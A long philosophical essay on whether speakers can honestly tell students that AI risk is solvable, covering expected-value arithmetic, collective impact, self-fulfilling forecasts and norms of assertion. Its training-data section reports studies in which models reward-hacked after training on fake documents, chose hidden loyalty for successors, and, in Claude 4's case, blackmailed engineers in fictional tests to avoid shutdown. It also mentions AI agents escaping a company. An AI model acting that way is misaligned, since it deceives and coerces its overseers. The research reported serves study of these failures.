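The researcher's 40% doesn't quite imply the first claim. If a friend tosses a coin and covers it, you will put the chance of heads at 50%, though nothing you do can change how it landed. Some of her uncertainty may be like that. She may not know whether powerful AI is easy to control, and if it isn't, students can't change that.

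In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky (2023) calls a case "open" if the outcome depends on what people do from now on, and "closed" if it is already settled. Climate change is open, because cutting emissions would still make it much less severe. It would be closed if the world had passed a tipping point that made the worst outcome inevitable. AI looks open, since companies are still deciding what to build and governments what to allow.

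The second claim is plausible too, because people build AI and could build it more carefully. One version of it is trivially true, since powerful AI would not kill anybody if everyone on earth refused to build it. But the researcher needs to believe that the effort people might realistically make would help.

The third claim is often plausible for someone who does useful work, though the increase will normally be tiny, and for some people it will be zero or negative. The fourth is almost always false. Thousands of people may be working on the problem, and survival may depend on things that none of them controls. Even Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983, may not have been decisive, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

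### The arithmetic

Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI risk together raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Each person's average share is 0.1 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Although a student who hoped to be the person who saved the world should regard that share as negligible, it amounts to about 82,000 expected lives. That figure is the number of lives at stake, about 8.2 billion, multiplied by the chance of saving them.

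A recruiter who told the student "Your career will save 82,000 people" would mislead her badly. On this simple picture, she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference for everybody, and otherwise humanity's fate will be the same with or without her.

One more person may also add less than the average, because the first people in a field usually take the most promising projects. If the total benefit grows with the square root of the number of people, so that four times as many people produce twice the benefit, the next person adds about half the average.

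She may also take a job that somebody else would have done nearly as well. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with her effort and what would have happened without it. If the runner-up would have been nine tenths as good, she adds a tenth of what the job achieves. Her impact would be larger if the runner-up did other useful work on AI safety instead.

Some work does harm. A safety technique might help a company sell a dangerous model sooner, and a clumsy campaign might turn a senator against a good bill. On the other hand, a few people are in positions to do far more than average.

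| Assumption | Change in the chance of survival | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Average share | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| Diminishing returns, so the next person adds half the average | 1 in 200,000 | 41,000 |
| The same, and a replacement would do nine tenths as well | 1 in 2,000,000 | 4,100 |
| Diminishing returns, with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 |
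| The same, but the harm would be twice as large as the help | −1 in 1,000,000 | −8,200 |
| A position with 100 times the average influence | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |

All these figures depend on my made-up assumption that the 10,000 people raise the chance of survival by 10 points. If they raise it by only a tenth of a point, the average share is 1 in 10 million, or 820 expected lives. If their work is useless, the average share is zero. Multiplying by the world's population can make a guess look impressive, so a speaker who quotes "82,000 lives" should say where she got her estimate of the whole field's effect.

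### Miners and voters

Dividing the total benefit by the number of helpers can also give the wrong answer about what someone should do. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, counts this as the first of five mistakes in moral mathematics. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise a lift and save them. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, and a fifth person will take your place if you go. Dividing the hundred lives by four gives you a share of 25, which favors joining the four, but ten more people are saved if you go elsewhere.

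You should leave the miners and save the other ten people, who will die without you. If you stay, you can claim credit for a quarter of the hundred lives, which is more than ten, but the miners will survive whether or not you help.

In another version, nobody can take your place, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. If you leave, all hundred miners die, although counting only your quarter share of the rescue, 25 lives, would favour leaving. Each of the four rescuers makes a difference of a hundred lives, even though together they save only a hundred. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough, they still save everyone together, but none of them individually makes a difference.

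A student choosing a career may face either situation. If forty good applicants want the same research post, she is like the rescuer whom someone else would replace. If a small team needs a fourth person with her skills and can't find one, she would add much more than her share of the credit.

Parfit also argues that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances when the stakes are very high. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were 200 million Americans at the time, so the expected benefit of one vote for the better candidate is twice the average benefit to each American of that candidate winning. A person who cares about others may therefore have good reason to vote.

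He also imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. A reactor has many components, and each carries that risk every day, so ignoring them all would soon lead to a catastrophe.

I find this convincing about reactors and mostly convincing about elections, but less so when the small chance is a guess. An engineer can test a valve thousands of times, and election forecasters have decades of results. Nobody can rerun the next thirty years with and without one student. That doesn't make her chance of mattering zero, but she has more reason to doubt a figure of 1 in 100,000 than the engineer has to doubt his.

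### When the average is the wrong number

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that small contributions can matter, using the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but every 25th makes him order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. On average, then, buying one chicken causes one more chicken to suffer.

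More generally, if n people act and one of their acts, though no one knows which, triggers a result of size B, the expected effect of each act is B / n, which equals the average share. Kagan rejects the idea that each person owns a share of a joint result, but he gets the same figure from each person's chance of triggering it.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that the chance of triggering a result often isn't 1 in n. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure his purchase won't be the 18,001st, so the expected number of extra shirts is practically zero rather than one. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack, which absorbs the effect of one customer's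 purchase.

As with Yudkowsky's log odds, one act therefore matters more when the outcome is close to a tipping point. Suppose a senator will back a bill on AI if at least 500 people write to her in a month. If she usually gets between 20 and 60 letters, one more will do almost nothing. But if other people will send between 450 and 550, with every number equally likely, one more letter has about a 1 in 100 chance of being the 500th, which is five times the average share of 1 in 500.

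Budolfson's objection applies better to some work on AI than to other work. A company that has fixed a release date may be as unaffected by one more memo raising concerns as Richard is by one more sale. But if a hundred people each look for flaws in a different part of a system, a person who finds a dangerous flaw may have done something useful whatever the others find.

### Helping without making a difference

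Nefsky thinks a person can help even when her act makes no difference. In one of her examples, adapted from Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand thirsty men are in a desert. A cart will divide the water equally among the men. One more pint gives each man an extra drop, too little to notice, but if nobody adds a pint, the men all stay thirsty. Parfit thought each person should add his pint because of what the group does together, and he was inclined to believe that even an unnoticeable benefit is real.

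Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, says that many people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton thought their votes would make a little progress towards electing her. They didn't imagine that one ballot would decide the election. Nefsky thinks they were right about something, and that a person can make progress towards a result without deciding it. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, which discusses her view, calls such help a "non-superfluous causal contribution".

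Not every contribution counts as help in her sense. Suppose three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4. One walker has $5, another has $10, and the third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them. The quarter would raise the total to $15.25, which still buys only three. The third walker would have taken part without helping.

Some contributions to AI safety may make little difference. For example, a student who writes the ninth summary of a paper that already has eight good ones has joined the effort, but she may not have helped anyone.

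If Nefsky is right, "you can help" may be true of a student whose work has no chance of changing the outcome. I doubt that most students would understand it that way. They would expect helping to improve the odds, and a student who gave up medicine to help in a way that didn't improve them would have reason to complain. The researcher should use "help" in the ordinary sense unless she is prepared to explain Nefsky's.

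Nefsky also argues that any duty to contribute is imperfect, meaning that people must contribute enough of the time but needn't take every opportunity. A person who cares about the climate may still drive to the beach on a particular Sunday, and a student who accepts that she can help with AI risk may still spend the evening at the cinema.

### How many people are working on it

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 did other work. The count is probably too low, because a reader named organisations that the search had missed. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the number working on major AI risks at "several thousand", including people at universities and the large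 AI companies.

If 1,100 people could achieve the 10-percentage-point reduction in risk that I assumed for 10,000, each would reduce the risk by an average of 1 in 11,000, which is about 745,000 expected lives saved. But a field about a ninth of the size would probably achieve less.

80,000 Hours has long told readers to look for problems that are large, neglected and solvable, and for work that suits them. The small size of the AI safety field is good evidence that it is neglected, and a newcomer to a neglected field has a better chance of finding something important that nobody has done. But the field's size isn't evidence of tractability, which is how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort solves. A field can be small because people have overlooked it or because they have tried it and made no progress.

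Growth doesn't show that the work succeeds either. The field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and over part of that time the median estimate of doom in the AI Impacts surveys doubled. This doesn't mean that safety researchers made things worse, since greater risk attracts more researchers, and the risk might have risen further without them. To know what they achieved, we would have to compare the world with one in which they had all chosen other careers.

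### What followed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as SmarterX quotes it. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and SmarterX later counted more than 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

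CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers wanted the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more carefully reported that they wanted tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. So even if the government had done everything the signers asked, AI development might not have slowed.

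OpenAI and Anthropic both issued statements supporting the letter. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress becomes fast enough, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. The letter clearly prompted these statements, but they are a modest result, because a company can say that a slowdown may be necessary one day without changing anything now.

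OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer, but campaigners have little basis for crediting the letter. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said a security breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He meant the escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company had revealed a week before the letter. The breach alone could also explain why Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

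The breach probably also made people more willing to sign the letter. If so, the letter and the pause came close together because the breach led to both.

The letter could still matter. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments must prepare for a slowdown in advance, because it will be too late to start preparing once they need one. If he is right, the letter's main benefit may come years later, when somebody needs a way to verify that a rival has stopped training. Even then, it would be hard to say how much the letter had contributed.

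It is even harder to credit any one signer. Nolan's headline would have read "more than 1,200" whether the number was 1,210 or 1,290, so most engineers could each have left their name off without anyone noticing. Amodei's and Pachocki's names probably attracted much of the attention. An engineer who talked a chief scientist into signing would have done much more than one who only signed.

### What she can say to each listener

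A student has the most choice about what to do and the least idea whether she will be good at it. If all three hundred students in the hall joined the field and each raised the chance of survival by 1 in 200,000, together they would raise it by about 0.15 percentage points. The researcher may prefer a more stirring claim, since people are more willing to act if they think their efforts will work, but students might choose careers because of it. She could say, "This isn't settled, and people working together may be able to change how it goes. If the work suits you, you could improve our chances slightly, though it's very unlikely that everything will depend on you."

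The voter's chance is much smaller, but voting takes only an hour. If the chance of deciding the election is Parfit's 1 in 100 million, and the better candidate would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, one vote is worth about 0.8 expected lives, which is a lot for an hour. If the voter can tell which candidate is better on AI only 60% of the time, and the wrong one would do equal harm, the figure falls to about 0.16. In a state that one party always wins, it is close to zero. An accurate message would be, "Your vote almost certainly won't decide the election. But if the race is close and the candidates differ on AI, there's a small chance that it will matter to a great many people."

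An employee at an AI company is more like Parfit's nuclear engineer. She may see a faulty test or a strange result that nobody outside the company knows about. A colleague might catch it too, but if everybody relies on a colleague to report it, nobody will. The researcher could tell her, "You may notice a danger that the rest of us can't see. Reporting it might stop an unsafe release, so don't assume that somebody else will report it."

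Legislators are the most likely of the four to decide something, though most bills pass or fail by more than one vote. Suppose a senator has a 1 in 50 chance of casting the deciding vote on a law that would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. She changes that chance by 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times the average share of the 10,000 people. Gavin Newsom stopped SB 1047 by himself when he vetoed it, but nobody knows whether he changed the chance of a catastrophe. It would be accurate to tell a senator, "Your vote could decide whether this bill passes. I think the bill would reduce the risk, but I can't promise that it would prevent a catastrophe."

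## Can confidence make itself true?

The researcher can't promise a senator that a bill will prevent a catastrophe. But people often work harder for a cause they expect to win, so promising success to enough of them might make it more likely. She could then deny that her confidence was deceitful, because it helped bring about the success she promised.

The philosopher William James gave the best-known example in *The Sentiment of Rationality*. A climber in the Alps can escape from a ledge only by a dangerous leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, he jumps well and lands safely, but if he doesn't, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, jumps in despair, and falls. James concludes that the climber is wise to believe what he wants to be true, because believing it helps make it true.

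This is convincing about the climber, but he has to jump whatever the odds are, so overestimating them can't lead him to a worse choice. If there were a hut an hour back down the path, he would need to know whether his chance was 90% or 30%. A student deciding between AI safety and medicine also has an alternative, so she needs accurate odds too. Confidence also helps only if a person could cross the gap. Nobody has ever jumped nine metres, so confidence can't get a climber across a twelve-metre crevasse.

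In *The Will to Believe*, James gives an example in which confidence works only if many people share it. A few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers because the robbers can count on each other, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If every passenger believed that the whole carriage would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. If only one passenger is convinced, he will probably get shot. The passengers' trust in each other also can't change technical facts. If the bridge ahead has collapsed, the train will fall into the river even if they have overpowered the robbers.

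### When a forecast changes the odds

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, asked whether a published forecast can be accurate if people react to it. Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. They proposed allowing for the reaction and looking for a forecast that would still be right after people had reacted.

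Let p be the chance of success that a speaker announces, and let f(p) be the real chance once everyone believes her. Her announcement is accurate only if p = f(p), which makes p a fixed point of f. If f has no sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point.

Suppose the chance of success is f(p) = 0.10 + 0.30p, where p is the probability people assign to success. If everyone thinks success is impossible, the chance is 10%, and each extra percentage point of confidence raises it by 0.3 percentage points.

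| Announced chance | Real chance once everyone believes it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points too low |
| 14.3% | 14.3% | none |
| 40% | 22% | 18 points too high |
| 90% | 37% | 53 points too high |

The only accurate announcement is about 14%, because p = 0.10 + 0.30p gives p = 0.10 / 0.70. A speaker who announces 90% raises the chance of success to 37% if people believe her, but her forecast is still false. The benefit lasts only while they believe it. If they learn that the real chance is 37% and believe that instead, it falls to 21%. If they then believe 21%, it falls to 16%, and it soon settles at about 14%. Anyone who defends announcing 90% therefore has to justify it as a noble lie, even though it raises the chance of success.

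The defence is stronger if success depends on confidence passing a threshold. Suppose success has a 5% chance when people believe it is less than 50% likely, and an 85% chance otherwise. Then both 5% and 85% are accurate once people believe them. Similarly, a sound bank survives if its customers expect it to and leave their money in, but fails if they expect it to fail and all withdraw. Someone who tells them that the bank is doomed may turn out to be right and still be to blame, because the prediction can cause the withdrawals.

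Even with a threshold, a speaker can't honestly announce 85% unless she expects people to believe her. If she thinks she has only a 30% chance of convincing them, her own estimate should be about 29% (0.30 × 85% + 0.70 × 5%). Announcing 29% would not be accurate either, because if people believed it, their confidence would be below the threshold and the chance would fall to 5%. She can avoid this problem by describing both outcomes: "This will very probably work if most of us expect it to, and almost certainly fail if we don't." That statement is true whichever outcome people come to expect, and it gives them a reason for confidence.

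Both examples assume that everyone hears the announcement and believes it, but the researcher is talking to three hundred students. Suppose the chance of success follows the first formula and depends on the average belief of a million people whose efforts matter. They all now think the chance is 20%, which makes the actual chance 16%. If she persuades the three hundred students that it is 90%, the average belief rises by only about 0.02 points and the actual chance by only about 0.006 points. The students then overestimate the chance of success by 74 points.

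### Which parts of the AI problem are like this

Agreements to slow down are the most like the bank. A government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to sign a treaty, and if neither signs, both will feel they were right. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* similarly argues that when Americans treat international law as a dead letter, "by treating it this way they make it so". But confidence alone wouldn't be enough for an AI treaty. It would be a mistake to trust a rival that is secretly training a more powerful model, so each side also needs a way to check what the other is doing.

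Governments and companies can also make conditional promises. If five companies each promise to pause once the other four have verifiably paused, none has to believe beforehand that the others will. A speaker who wants an agreement can argue for promises like these without exaggerating the chances of reaching one.

The belief that a race is inevitable may also bring one about. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. But he also calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz took his thesis to be that the prize is too great for us to trust anyone in the race to slow it down. If every executive believes this about the others, each has a reason to keep racing. So Amodei's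 warning about self-fulfilling beliefs applies to his own claim of inevitability as well as to the pessimists'.

It is also a poor reason for pessimists to keep quiet. Someone who thinks doom is 95% likely unless governments act is asking them to act, and her forecast would prove false if they did. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly".

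Some people suspect that warnings about AI have already helped to cause what they warned against. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong thread, quotes the researcher Richard Ngo on Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. Ngo says Alexander significantly influenced several of the leading AI companies, which are now in such a race, and suggests that he may have "summoned" Moloch. As an example, Ngo points to a post in which one person calls the essay the blog post they think about most often. The thread also lists *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series about the race to superintelligence. It's hard to know how much either mattered, since companies that expected to make billions from AI might have competed anyway.

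Confidence in an alignment method doesn't affect whether it works, for example whether a training method still works on a more powerful model. But confidence can draw people into research, which makes it somewhat more likely that someone will find a better method.

The researcher's claim that "This is solvable" covers both whether a workable method exists and whether people will find and use it. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that such a method exists and, if it does, a 75% chance that people will find it in time and use it. Her overall estimate is then 60%. Even if her confidence spread to everyone and made them certain to find and use any workable method, the chance of success would rise only to 80%. Confidence could not justify announcing 95%, because it cannot change what is technically possible.

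### When confidence lowers the odds

Confidence can also make people careless. Suppose f(p) = 0.80 − 0.50p, so that success becomes less likely the more people expect it. Announcing 90% would lower the real chance to 35%, while announcing 20% would raise it to 70%. The only accurate announcement is about 53%, so a lie that improved the odds would have to be more pessimistic than that.

In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious that his forecast has failed. If it's all right to announce 90% because confidence helps, it should also be all right to announce 20% because fear helps, and listeners could then learn very little from either number.

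In extreme cases, there may be no accurate verdict to announce. If a company drops its precautions whenever an expert calls its model safe and adds plenty whenever she calls it dangerous, either verdict will turn out wrong. She can still tell the company, "It's safe only if you keep the precautions."

A hopeful message about AI probably encourages both effort and carelessness. Expecting success may lead a student to study harder or an engineer to skip a test. The psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002) found that graduates who expected to find a job later received more offers, but those who often daydreamed about it received fewer. The graduates who expected jobs may have been better candidates. Still, the result suggests that optimistic people aren't necessarily complacent, and that picturing success can take the place of working for it.

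Nobody has measured how people's confidence affects the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a speaker who overstates the chance of a good outcome can't be sure she is making a catastrophe less likely.

### "Believing in" a project

In *Believing In* (2024), Anna Salamon tries to explain how people can commit to something without distorting their forecasts. Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better. At an early test session there, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people".

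She first took this for confusion, but later decided that they meant something else. She thinks believing in a project means investing in it and expecting a good return. She compares it to a kickstarter, where people publicly pledge money for something that can go ahead only if enough of them do. A baker can believe in his new bakery, work long hours, and not be very surprised if it fails. It makes sense for him to prefer good projects to bad ones, but not for a weather forecaster to prefer sunshine when estimating the chance of rain.

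Salamon may write a difficult email as though it will take her three hours, because this tells her how long to spend on each sentence. She knows it will probably take longer. She learned to separate the target from the forecast partly by spending about 20 hours on hard games, trying as hard as she could to win while knowing that she would probably lose. If other people can learn this, then a person can try her hardest without overestimating her chances, and even James's climber might manage a good jump while thinking "probably not". (Pettit's hopeful person similarly works as if the odds were better than she believes.)

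But a chief executive who wants staff or investors has a reason to exaggerate his company's prospects. To distinguish deception from honest "believing in", Salamon proposes asking whether the executive's words would still have their intended effect if listeners could see how he came to say them. "I've put my savings into this, here is how it could work, and it may well fail" would pass this test, but "We're certain to succeed" would fail it if he said so because certainty attracts investors.

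The speaker who announces 90% to raise the real chance to 37% fails this test, because nobody who knew her method would believe her number. A speaker who says "it will very probably work if most of us expect it to" passes. The researcher also passes if she tells the students, "I believe in this work. I've given it ten years, and I think there's a 40% chance of catastrophe anyway."

One reader who reviewed Salamon's essay thought "believing in" something is just an ordinary belief that investing in it will pay off, plus a public commitment. The reader also suspected that the three-hour email involved some half-aware self-deception. The first point seems right, so the researcher needs grounds for telling students "I believe in this field", just as she does for "you can help solve it".

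### Deciding that something will happen

The philosopher David Velleman argues that when a person decides what to do, she can believe she will do it before she has evidence, because the belief helps make it true. For example, a woman who decides to go to a party can say "I'll be at the party" without working it out from how often she goes to parties. If she had decided to stay at home, "I'll be at home" would have been just as accurate.

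Berislav Marušić goes further in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as a smoker who resolves to quit although he knows that most people who try to quit fail. Marušić thinks the smoker can reasonably believe he will succeed, because quitting is up to him and he has good reasons to do it. A smoker who says "I'm quitting, but I'll probably be smoking again by June" hardly seems to have resolved to quit. Critics can reply that the smoker needs to think about his past failures to avoid another one, and that his life insurer should certainly go by the statistics.

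Even if Marušić is right, his argument covers only what is up to the person making the resolution. The researcher can say "I'll still be working on this in five years" because she has decided to, but she can't decide that a workable method exists or that a rival laboratory will use it. Much of "We're going to solve this" is therefore a forecast about other people and about how AI works, even though it sounds like a resolution.

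### Speakers who persuade themselves

A speaker might avoid lying by coming to believe her own confident message. Salamon warns that a chief executive may find it easiest to deceive others by first deceiving himself, and may then be harmed by his own false beliefs. For example, he might sincerely tell investors that the company can't fail, and borrow against his house because he believes it.

In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied debaters at international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to one side of a motion, and the debaters' own opinions then moved towards that side, even though they knew the assignment was random and the researchers paid them for accurate answers. Paying ten times as much didn't remove the effect. A researcher who has repeatedly told students that the problem is solvable, and whose department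 needs applicants, has more reason than the debaters did to persuade herself.

A reviewer of Salamon's essay describes a friend with large projects who achieves more than his comrades think possible "because he has delusion on his side". Delusion may have helped him, but we hear more about people like him who succeeded than about equally deluded people who lost their savings. When a speaker deludes herself about AI, much of the harm may fall on her listeners.

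She is sincere, so she isn't lying, but she can still be careless. She could write down her estimate before she starts giving talks and compare it with her estimate a year later. If it has risen by 20 points and she can't name anything she has learned that explains the rise, her own speeches have probably persuaded her. Yudkowsky's warning about comfortable assumptions applies to her, and an equally strict warning would apply to a gloomy speaker whose books sell better when people expect disaster.

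### Gloomy text in training data

A separate claim is that pessimists may cause a catastrophe through what they write, even if no human believes them. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, including stories and essays about AI turning against people. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that training a model to predict an essay about powerful AI with bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals itself.

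Researchers at Anthropic tested something similar that year, as AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes. They trained one version of Claude, the company's AI model, on fake documents saying that Claude constantly exploits flaws in how people score its work, and another version on documents saying that it never does. The first version cheated more on a difficult task, but even simple further training in how to behave removed most of the difference.

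For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, first for scenarios that also appeared in documents added to the training text, then for scenarios the researchers had held back.

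| Training text | Matching questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seemed to make these models behave worse, but adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. After further training of the kind companies use to make models helpful and safe, the model given extra text about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. When Tice and colleagues added such text late in training instead, some of the harm lasted. The models were far weaker than leading ones, and the test had them choose between two written answers, which is very different from running a company's computers.

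Anthropic has found signs of the same thing in a commercial model. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had covered chat but not situations where it acted on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI behaves. The researchers think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that such text can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. Silicon Canals, which had reported that cause as proven, published a correction in October 2026.

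AI Futures Project, which wrote the grim scenario *AI 2027*, has an obvious stake in the question. It argues that the later stages of training matter far more than anything a model picks up from the internet, and cites Claude 4's mostly helpful behaviour as evidence. Kutasov and colleagues' finding weakens this argument, because Claude 4 misbehaved where its later training had a gap. AI Futures Project's other arguments are stronger. One more scenario is a tiny fraction of the text that companies train on, and if gloomy text turns out to be dangerous, companies can leave it out or add better examples.

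So the experiments give AI companies a reason to choose their training text carefully. A commenter on Turner's post also wanted the owners of websites about misalignment to make their pages harder for companies to collect. That seems sensible, and it doesn't require anyone to change what they say to people.

None of this would justify telling the students that the risk is 5%. The researcher's lecture won't reach a model unless somebody publishes it, and even then it would be a few thousand words among trillions. Avoiding grim text would also be a bad rule, since many of the documents that improved Tice and colleagues' models described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. If the researcher publishes her 40% estimate and worries about its effect on future models, she can ask AI companies to leave her essay out of their training data.

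## What scientists, advocates and counsellors each owe their listeners

Students usually know who is talking to them, and this affects how they interpret a hopeful message. Suppose a researcher, an organiser from a group that wants to ban superintelligence, and a counsellor from the university's health service visit the same hall in one week. Each says, "This is solvable, and you can help solve it." All three put the chance of catastrophe at 40%, but none of them mentions it. The students will probably take the researcher to be summing up the evidence. They will expect the organiser to make the best case for joining her group, and they may hear the counsellor's words as encouragement. So the researcher could mislead most of the students with a sentence that would mislead few of them if the organiser said it.

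### What a speaker needs before she asserts something

A norm of assertion is a rule about whether a speaker must believe a claim, know it or have evidence for it before asserting it. The simplest norm is to assert only what one believes. Scientists, advocates and counsellors who say the problem is solvable all satisfy this norm if they think it is.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends a stricter norm, that people should assert only what they know. *Knowledge Norms*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how ordinary conversation gives this some support. If a man tells you that the last train has gone, you can fairly ask how he knows, and he can't reply that he never claimed to know. If he says "Well, I think it's gone", he has retreated to a weaker claim. It also seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that her lottery ticket has lost before the draw, even if the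 chance of error is one in a million. Williamson's norm rules out saying "This is solvable" for now, because nobody knows whether a workable method exists, but it allows "I think this is solvable".

Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), rejects the knowledge norm. She thinks a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it, whether or not she does. The researcher may satisfy this norm, since she has studied the problem for years. A counsellor who has only read the headlines probably doesn't, so she should leave it to others to call the problem "solvable". Edward Hinchman, in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017), drops even the requirement that the belief be reasonable for the speaker. He judges her assertion by what she helps her audience to believe.

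### Reporting what one doesn't believe

Lackey's argument rests on cases like Stella's, which Tebben quotes in full in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*. Stella teaches fourth grade and has believed in creationism since she was a small child. She knows that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion, in which a speaker disbelieves a claim for reasons unrelated to evidence but asserts it because she sees that the evidence strongly supports it.

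Most philosophers who discuss Stella think she did nothing wrong. Yet if lying is asserting what one believes to be false, she lied to her class, and that judgment seems too harsh. Pruss (2011), in *Sincerely Asserting What You Do Not Believe*, would say she didn't lie, because he denies that such assertions are always lies.

John Turri doubts that selfless assertions exist. He gave people stories like Stella's, and most of them thought the character did believe what she said, even when the story stated that she didn't. Tebben replies that these people had rejected part of the story, so their answers can't settle whether a teacher may say what she really disbelieves. Turri also suggests that Stella speaks for the educational establishment, much as a copywriter speaks for a toothpaste company. Tebben answers with the example of Bruno, who speaks for no institution. Depression has convinced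 Bruno that his life will be miserable, but he knows that the belief comes from his illness. He considers his loving family and stable job and, trying to tell his wife the truth, says that he has a happy future ahead of him.

A researcher could be in Bruno's position. Suppose she has slept badly for months and can't shake the conviction that everyone will be dead by 2030, but she goes through the evidence and finds that it supports a risk of about 40%. She can properly tell her students "about 40%", although she doesn't believe it at three in the morning. She should probably ask a colleague to check her reading first, since people are tempted to blame unwelcome conclusions on their mood.

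The defence of selfless assertion doesn't cover noble lies. If a speaker puts the risk at 95% because of the evidence, she doesn't read that evidence as supporting a hopeful forecast. She would be making the forecast to comfort people, which wasn't Stella's reason for her assertion.

### Schneider's double bind

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists face a "double ethical bind". They have to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also want to prevent a disaster, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. To get that coverage, he said, they have to offer "scary scenarios" and make "little mention of any doubts". He said that each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

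Critics usually left out the last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and attributed to Schneider words he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider (1996) answered that he had been complaining about soundbites, because nobody gets enough time in the media to give all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He also advised scientists to write at several lengths, from short articles to books, so people who wanted the caveats could find them.

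Simon plainly misrepresented Schneider. But Schneider did say in the interview that scientists have to play down doubts, and his written caveats help only the people who read them. A student who hears a cheerful ten-minute talk and never opens the book will keep the impression the talk gave her.

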